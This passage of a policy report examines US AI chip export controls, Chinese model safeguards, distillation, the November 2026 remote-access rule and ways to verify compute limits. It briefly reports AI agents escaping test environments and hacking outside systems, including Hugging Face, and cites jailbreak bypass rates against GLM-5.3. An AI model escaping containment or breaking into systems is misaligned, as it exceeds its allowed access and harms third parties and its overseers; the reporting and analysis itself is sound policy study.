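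These tests are a better measure of what an attacker can obtain than of how careful a developer is. CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that their developers normally add, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its online service. That is a fair test of the risk, since attackers can do the same, but Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests.

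Other evaluators have also found weak safeguards:

- SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in cyberattack or dual-use biology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.
- The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The American models in that test had some of their safeguards switched off, so it does not show how theirs would have compared.
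- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64–100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

CAISI has a national interest in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and part of its role is to advance American leadership in AI. This could influence which tests it chooses and which findings it emphasises. But it also publishes results that favour Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In its May 2026 evaluation, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

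CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, graded 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These ratings make it harder to dismiss concerns about Chinese safeguards as American bias, since a Chinese evaluator would have an interest in favoring Chinese models. The tests did not rank Chinese models against American ones.

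The gap is also clearest among the most capable models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, across a broader range of models, open-weight and closed models had similar safety scores except on biological risks. This comparison groups models by how developers release them, not by country, so it is only indirect evidence about Chinese developers.

### Company policies and Chinese regulation

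Company policies can show how a developer plans to handle danger, whereas refusal tests cover a finished model. Seven experts, one based in Beijing, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with overall scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Do US chip controls restrict it? | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | B− |
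| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

The three Chinese companies have an average score of 0.74, and the other six average 1.54. None of the three has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But access to chips is not enough to make a developer careful, since the American company xAI and the French company Mistral can both buy Nvidia's best chips and still scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba.

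Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's grades rely largely on public information, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. A company that takes precautions without publishing them would therefore score badly. Published promises also may not last. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models come close to dangerous thresholds.

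Chinese companies leave more of their safety work to the state. The index attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation, and its reviewers criticised Z.ai for deferring entirely to government guidance. That guidance has begun to cover more extreme risks. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological risks and the risk of losing control of AI. The newsletter also covered the third version of China's AI safety governance framework that month.

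Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more cautiously than its earlier models. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. It then released the weights. Fasano and colleagues tested the model the following month, and their results suggest that these precautions did little to stop a determined attacker.

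### What open weights change

The British government's AI Security Institute explains the risk of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy on a private computer, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

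However, an open model is easier to inspect. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's permission, and UK AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. Users can also adapt the model, rely on a version that no company can change, and keep their data private, though this privacy makes it harder for others to see how they use the model.

The danger of an open model depends on its capabilities. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short cyber tasks and one from the previous November on simulated attacks against company networks. That put it four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, released in August, can build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview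 could in April.

Estimates also vary with the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, which DeepSeek could not have trained its model to pass.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. When the British and American institutes asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable American models did so in 20 cases on average.

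### Why Chinese companies release their weights

A shortage of chips gives a developer one reason to publish its model's weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own hardware. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company still planned to release the weights within days. Cloud companies outside China could then serve K3 on chips that Moonshot was not allowed to buy.

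Moonshot had already released an open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, so the shortage in July cannot explain its general policy of releasing open weights. Mistral, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models without facing chip controls.

Commercial strategy explains much of the pattern. A foreign customer who might hesitate to send data to a Chinese company can run an open model privately. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the US Congress, argues that permissive licences and low prices have sped up global adoption of Chinese AI and helped Chinese developers improve their models faster. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* adds that government support contributed substantially to the success of open models but was not the only reason for it.

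These motives can reinforce each other, since open release can help a company both cope with a shortage of chips and win foreign customers. If scarcity were the main cause, the Chinese companies with the fewest chips would be the most likely to publish their best models, and companies that obtained more chips would start to keep theirs closed. Without a comparison of companies' chip supplies and release decisions, it is reasonable to infer that the controls encouraged open release, but not that they caused it.

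Beijing could also end the release of open-weight models. RANE describes talks in July 2026 about licensing or restricting exports of advanced Chinese models, possibly including open-weight ones. China introduced new AI export controls that autumn, and Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight".

### Distillation

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. When that model belongs to a rival, much of the heavy computation runs on the rival's chips.

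In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation" of American models. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. Adding Moonshot to the list could make it even harder for the company to get American chips, and so increase its incentive to distil American models.

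The accusation does not show how much compute Moonshot saved. An American company may notice many queries from suspicious accounts, but it needs other evidence to link them to a particular developer. Even a confirmed link would not show how much the answers improved the final model. Distillation would also be attractive even without chip controls, because copying a rival's work takes fewer resources than repeating it.

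Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's poor results on exploits. The explanation is plausible because American models often refuse to write exploits, which leaves a rival with fewer examples to learn from. But less compute or different training data could produce the same weakness.

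### Did the controls make developers less careful?

There is almost no evidence for comparing the safety of Chinese developers' systems before and after the chip controls. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of today's safety tests and company frameworks for systems like ChatGPT came later.

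A shortage of chips could plausibly make AI developers less careful about safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that Chinese developers spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. Some of those engineers might otherwise have worked on safety, though they might equally have worked on making models more capable. A developer that is short of compute may also run fewer safety tests.

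The available comparisons do not support a strong effect of chip restrictions on safety. The low scores of xAI and Mistral show that developers can neglect safety without a shortage of chips. GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks much better in 2026 than DeepSeek's models had in 2025, although the controls remained in force. Because these models come from different companies, the difference is only weak evidence that Chinese safeguards are improving. A better test would follow several Chinese companies over time and check whether those that lost the most access to chips fell behind the others on safety.

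### Slower developers and accidents at the frontier

Even if restricted developers are less careful, they may do less harm because their models are weaker. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The gap narrowed despite the controls, but USCC credits American companies' lead partly to their advantage in compute. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up sooner and released equally capable models with the same weak safeguards.

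If smuggling replaced 27% of the compute that the controls denied China, total harm would rise only if each smuggled chip did more than 3.7 times as much harm as a legal one. Many of the smuggled chips would be used by the same companies for the same work, so a difference that large would have to come from a change in behaviour, such as publishing weights they would otherwise have kept private. This calculation is only a guide, because harm may rise suddenly when a model gains a dangerous ability.

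Developers with unrestricted access to chips have also had serious accidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases of agents escaping and hacking outside systems. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of a developer's safety, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and one that publishes little may never report them.

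A model can refuse to help a criminal and still break out of a test environment while pursuing a task its own developer set, so tests that count refused requests do not measure this risk. American companies lead on safeguards against misuse, but they also have the most capable agents, which can do the most damage if they escape.

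## What the evidence implies for the design of AI compute controls

A government that wants to limit AI compute must decide which stage of the supply chain to control, which countries to cover, whether to license some sales, and whether to limit AI training directly. These decisions affect how much activity moves elsewhere and how much of it officials can still see.

### Machines, memory, chips, data centres or developers

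| Point of control | Suppliers | Main substitutes | Expected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | One | Older machines, at higher cost | Low for years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three main ones | Stockpiles, slower memory, Chinese memory | Low once stockpiles run out |
| Finished AI chips | One dominant company and several smaller ones | Smuggled, rented or Chinese chips | Moderate |
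| Data centres | Many | Another operator or country | High unless most countries are covered |
| AI developers | Many | Another developer's model | High |

Controls on lithography machines should cause the least displacement, because ASML has no competitor and SMIC's workarounds for lacking ASML's best machines are slow and costly. But factories keep their existing machines, so the controls take years to have their full effect. They also cost equipment makers their Chinese sales and depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Critics object that the controls give China a reason to develop its own machines, though China was already funding a domestic chip industry in 2014.

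A control on memory works faster, because every new AI chip needs new memory and China makes little high-bandwidth memory. Chinese buyers weakened the US control by stockpiling memory in the weeks before the deadline. Immediate enforcement would have prevented much of that, but it would also have disrupted companies that had no time to prepare.

Finished chips are easier to divert because a smuggler does not need to know how to make them. Smuggling may have replaced about a quarter of the compute that the controls denied China through 2025, though the estimate is very uncertain. Even so, controlling finished chips is the quickest way to reduce supply. Controls on machines and memory stop Chinese production from filling the gap later, so each type of control is more useful when the other is in place.

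Data centres may be a workable chokepoint despite their many operators, because they are hard to move and most depend on Nvidia for chips. A government that controls the chips can set conditions for everyone who installs them. In the precursor studies, controls on wholesalers worked more often than controls on pharmacies, which is a loose parallel.

Developers are the easiest to replace. When the United States blocked foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a capable Chinese substitute was available for download within four days. Controlling developers is still the most direct way to require safety precautions, which chip controls do not do.

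### The November 2026 rule

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to US export rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this exception by requiring a licence for the chips in any data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries.

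The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers data centres that take on such customers after their chips arrive. Data centres that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832.

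12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes fewer newer chips to reach the limit. A B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that US rules cover any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. At 4,800 each, it would take 2,500 chips to reach the limit.

A cluster just below the limit is small but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. A cluster of 758 of these chips could do the same work in about five months. Training one of today's largest models on it would take far longer.

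The rule adds up the TPP of linked sites because an operator could otherwise divide a large cluster among several buildings. Ten sites with 700 H100s each would have a TPP of about 11 million per site, which is below the limit, but 111 million together. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.

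This definition should restrict training more than everyday use. Sites that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so they would probably count as linked. Answering users' queries needs no such connection, so unrelated operators could each handle a share. Even so, small rentals could not easily replace the whole trade. If Chinese customers were renting 50,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, they would need at least 66 to 330 separate sites to keep each below the threshold.

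An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, could be a bigger weakness. It spares online shops and social media companies, but the same chips can train other kinds of AI. Inspectors can count the chips in a building much more easily than they can check what the chips are computing.

The early costs seem to be large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop supplying Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also describes banks suspending loans and data-centre operators trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A summary of the article, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), puts delayed or cancelled cloud business at $12.58 billion.

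Some of these reactions go further than the rule requires, just as American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers after others were listed. But the chips that operators are trying to sell are already abroad. Owners need a licence to transfer them within the five countries, yet those under financial pressure may be less careful about who buys them. A control meant to stop renting could therefore increase the supply of chips to smugglers.

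### How many countries to cover

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to most customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even those with no links to China. Both requirements leave gaps, because this one covers almost every use but adds only five countries, while the remote-access requirement applies everywhere but only to certain uses.

A country acting alone displaces the most trade when others sell the same product. South Korea replaced nearly all the hydrogen fluoride it had bought from Japan, and China bought European satellites when it could not buy American ones. The United States can control AI chips alone more effectively, because no other country sells a comparable product and US rules also cover many chips made abroad. It needs allies to control chipmaking machines. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*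 (2026) reports that some senators want to compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits. That would reduce displacement now, but Farrell and Newman's theory suggests that coercion could also lead allies to reduce their dependence on the United States.

Listing countries one at a time is less burdensome than licensing every sale, but it tends to move diversion to countries not yet on the list. The Mexican road study suggests that officials should look for diversion along the cheapest remaining routes. India and Japan are not among the five, but C4ADS has traced restricted chips through India, and prosecutors allege that one Super Micro order was to go through a Japanese company.

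Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government gave no country-by-country evidence for its choices. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the five countries have the most diversion, the most data centres or the least political influence, and it would be hard to judge later whether the list had worked. The rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries, and it includes a warning that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. Adding countries quickly could limit displacement, but it would make it harder for lawful companies to plan.

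The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have left fewer gaps. It combined worldwide licensing with country quotas and, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, classified customers by the home country of their ultimate parent company. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the framework would cover mainstream products regardless of how customers used them. The association represents companies that wanted to sell more chips, but wider coverage does affect more lawful trade. BIS never enforced the framework, so nobody knows how much displacement it would have prevented.

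Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Some business will probably move from local operators to American cloud companies, which are easier for US officials to supervise but still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers. Local competitors may reasonably see the exemption as favouritism, and the Super Micro case shows that an American headquarters does not guarantee compliance.

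Any list also works only if officials are willing to use it. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed to protect relations with China. The United States similarly waived sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s when it needed Pakistan's help. When officials suspend a control for diplomatic reasons, buyers have time to find alternatives.

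### Where Chinese demand might go next

| Possible destination | How visible it would be | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in unlisted countries | About as visible as before, if the host country cooperates | AI server imports rising faster than in similar countries |
| Many small rentals | Less visible | More customers and sites just below the threshold |
| Smuggled chips in China | Much less visible | Higher prices for smuggled chips and wider trade gaps |
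| Chinese chips | Less visible to foreign governments | Rising output, confirmed by teardowns |
| Chinese-owned data centres in the United States | More visible to US officials | Property, power and company records |

The last possibility exists because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so nothing is exported. Chinese developers would still have the compute, but it would be where US officials could most easily inspect it or cut it off. Developers who fear being cut off therefore have good reason to avoid this option.

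AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis' view that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit how the threshold works. It would also move training, the most sensitive activity, from rented clusters, where an operator can end access, to chips in China that no foreign government can reach. This shift could still serve the aim of reducing the total amount of training, because smuggled and Chinese chips are scarce and expensive, but it would set back efforts to know who is training what.

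Officials could apply the rule more selectively by granting licences to large Chinese customers that identify themselves and accept monitoring. This would not require changing the rule, since officials review applications case by case. It would keep more of the demand visible but allow more compute, the same compromise that licensed sales involve.

### Tracking chips after the sale

Controls on finished chips would cause less displacement if officials knew where the chips went. CNAS proposed that exporters notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, and that chip companies add location verification, which lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

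The simplest method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a random message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal cannot travel faster than about 300 km per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × response time in milliseconds

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply that reaches Singapore less than 13 milliseconds after the request cannot have come from Hainan or the mainland. A slow reply is inconclusive, because a busy network can delay a message even from the next building. The test also works less well near China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to reply in little more than a millisecond to show that it is not in China.

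The method locates the secret key, so it fails if someone can copy the key to another device. It cannot locate a chip that is offline, identify remote users, or recover a chip that has reached China. Most existing chips would need new software, which owners of smuggled chips will not install voluntarily.

Even so, a missing proof of location can be informative if honest owners have to provide one. CNAS suggests that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of receiving more chips. This could produce many false alarms. If a million chips are abroad and 1% are under repair in a given week, officials would have 10,000 missing proofs to explain. They could concentrate on owners with many missing proofs, since a scheme like the one alleged at Megaspeed would produce that pattern.

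The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. In mid-November 2026, according to ABC News, senators were still seeking legislation that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. By December 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in, beginning with its Blackwell generation. Because it is optional, the software helps honest owners prove compliance but does little to catch the rest. Nvidia strongly opposes mechanisms that would let someone disable a chip remotely, because attackers could misuse them.

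Location verification could itself cause displacement. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, while American politicians were calling for chip tracking. Buyers who distrust monitored chips may prefer Huawei's chips, or older Nvidia chips without the feature. This displacement matters less while Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

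Other measures rely on people. CNAS recommended rewarding whistleblowers, following a US securities programme that gives them 10–30% of the resulting penalty. This suits schemes like the alleged Super Micro one, in which many employees handle the paperwork. CNAS also supported raising BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. Both steps would increase the risk for smugglers without adding anything to the chips. However, investigators would find more evidence where there are potential informants, so a small, close-knit group would remain hard to detect.

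### Selling older chips under licence

A government can also reduce smuggling by allowing some legal sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made licensed sales possible for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. These include the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

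The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users in China and several other countries. Sales of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for the compute smuggled through 2025.

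Licensed sales reduce China's total compute only if each legal chip replaces more than one chip's worth of compute from other sources, which is unlikely. Suppose China buys 500,000 licensed chips and smuggling falls by 200,000. China then has 300,000 more chips overall, but 200,000 fewer hidden ones. In this example, total harm falls only if a hidden, smuggled chip does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a licensed one.

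Legal sales probably replace some smuggling. Epoch AI reported weaker demand for smuggled chips after the H20's return, which suggests this. Legal sales may do little to reduce Huawei's output while Huawei has more demand than it can meet, and the policy of allowing them can only work if Beijing lets companies buy.

Officials also have less visibility after a licensed sale. They know the first buyer and the declared users, but they have little power to check how a chip is used once it is in China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in an article for CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. Renting would also avoid adding to the permanent stock of chips in China.

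US policy partly encourages the opposite. The January rule allows case-by-case approval of exports from the United States to customers in China but keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A Chinese company that wants its own H200s therefore has a better chance of getting a licence if it installs them in Beijing than in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If visibility is the priority, officials should favour sites they can inspect.

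### A pause in one country

Export controls restrict an input to AI training. A government could also limit training itself, for example by pausing all runs above a certain size. The likely forms of displacement are familiar from other controls. Developers could train abroad, rush to start runs before the pause takes effect, split the work into smaller runs, or leave large-scale training to rivals that the pause does not cover.

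Moving training abroad is fairly easy to prevent. A pause that applied only to American territory could push training to American companies' data centres in Malaysia, which can still import chips under the November rule's exclusion. A pause that applied to American companies wherever their chips were would not have this gap. Smaller runs are harder to deal with, because a developer can improve a finished model by training it further, or train a smaller one on a larger model's answers. A compute limit would miss these methods unless it counted all the compute that went into a model, rather than each run separately.

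The most discussed objection to a pause is that it would hand the lead to less careful developers. In recent tests, Chinese models were about four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the model and the task. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, the Chinese developers would finish the year ahead. Many Chinese models also have weaker safeguards against misuse, though this is less informative about whether their developers would lose control of a more advanced system.

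One reply is that developers behind the leaders would slow down if the leaders stopped, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and may train on their models' answers. If a rival is six months behind and its progress falls to 60% of its former speed, it would need ten months to catch up. Chip controls could slow it further. But the rival might work harder once the lead was within reach, or its government might give it more money. There has been no earlier pause to study, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

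A second reply is that a country can lose its lead even when little training is displaced. Suppose American developers would have done 100 units of advanced training and Chinese developers 20, and that a complete American pause would prompt the Chinese developers to do 25. The displacement rate would be only 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05, and total training would fall from 120 units to 25, even though the Chinese developers would now lead.

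The relevant comparison depends on the source of the danger. If every large training run carries some risk of an accident, the pause has removed most of the risk, but the low displacement rate is not very reassuring if the main danger is that a careless developer will be the first to build a system with some decisive ability. Supporters and critics of a pause can therefore agree about how much training it would displace and still disagree about the policy.

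A pause by one company has less effect on the total. Its closest rivals may be American companies with equal access to chips, and its customers can switch to them at once. American developers' safety scores differ widely, so whether those rivals are less careful depends on which company pauses.

### An international limit

An agreement that included China would remove the most obvious place for training to move. Members could still train secretly, and countries that had not joined could train openly. The Khan network found workshops both inside and outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so membership alone would not be enough to prevent evasion.

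In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training on chips that inspectors know about. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on, and inspectors would check the fingerprints against the developer's records of its training runs. This is meant to reveal undeclared or oversized runs without making the developer publish the model.

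Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the chips keep accurate records and that the sample is random. It also covers only chips that inspectors know exist. Shavit's plan therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them, but not for chips that smugglers have already moved. Each of those chips makes a later agreement harder to verify, and today's estimates of China's compute leave out this effect of displacement.

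To find undeclared chips, governments would have to rely on evidence from purchases, informants, satellite images and electricity use. These methods work better on large sites. A million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a big power station produces, and would be very hard to hide. Ten thousand would need about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories use, and could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in about 12 days. Verification might therefore prevent secret training at the largest scale, but a limit low enough to stop a model like V3 would be much harder to enforce.

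An agreement would require unusual access to companies' computers, which governments may refuse because they fear spying. If it failed after several years, members that had complied would have fallen behind those that had not. But the chip register would help enforce export controls even if no agreement came into force.

### What to measure

Officials could use the deadline of 17 February 2027 to measure displacement if they have figures from before it, and they may have some. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas. A count of rented chips by country and customer would supply the denominator of the displacement rate, a figure researchers have lacked for almost every other control.

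The price of smuggled chips is the quickest indicator to respond, but it is ambiguous without a measure of quantity.

| Mark-up on smuggled chips | AI servers reaching China | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | More buyers are turning to smuggled chips |
| Rises | Fall | Enforcement is reducing supply |
| Falls | Rise | Smuggling is easier, or owners abroad are selling unwanted chips |
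| Falls | Fall | Buyers have found another source or need fewer chips |

The mark-up should be measured on the same chip model each month, because prices also fall as chips age. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price is a rough starting point.

Gaps between countries' trade records can supply the quantity, though the largest gap is not always the most informative. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The average value per server is more informative. Nanos and colleagues calculate $350,000–450,000 for servers linked to Indonesia and Malaysia, a price normally reached only by AI servers. If an AI server costs $450,000 and an ordinary one $15,000, an average of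 $400,000 means that almost nine in ten are AI servers. However, not all of those AI servers necessarily contain restricted chips, and newer models can raise the average without any increase in smuggling.

To find out whether the November rule moved the trade, researchers could repeat the method of the Russian sanctions study. They would compare listed with unlisted countries, AI servers with ordinary ones, and the months before the rule with those after. If trade jumped only for AI servers and only in unlisted countries, that would be good evidence of displacement.

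Data centre capacity provides a check on those imports. Ten thousand servers with eight H100s each would need about 112 megawatts. If a country imported that many but added only 40 megawatts of capacity for them, it would lack the power to run about 6,400 of them. Some might be in storage or waiting for power, but a gap that persisted for a year would suggest that servers had left the country. Nanos and colleagues say they consistently see more chips leaving the producing countries than data centres outside China can account for, though much of their evidence is private and they sell the data.

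Inspectors can look for unexplained demand as well as unexplained supply. If Chinese customers give up their rented clusters, rents should fall and capacity should sit idle. If the clusters stay full, inspectors should ask who replaced those customers and who owns the new customers. A sudden rise in customers from a country with few AI companies would deserve particular attention.

Domestic chip output takes the longest to respond. It should be measured in H100-equivalents, because Huawei can make more chips while making each one less powerful. The baseline for 2026 is about 880,000. Regular teardowns are also necessary, because a rise in output that relied on stockpiled or smuggled memory would be another form of diversion. Only growth in chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese memory would show domestic substitution.
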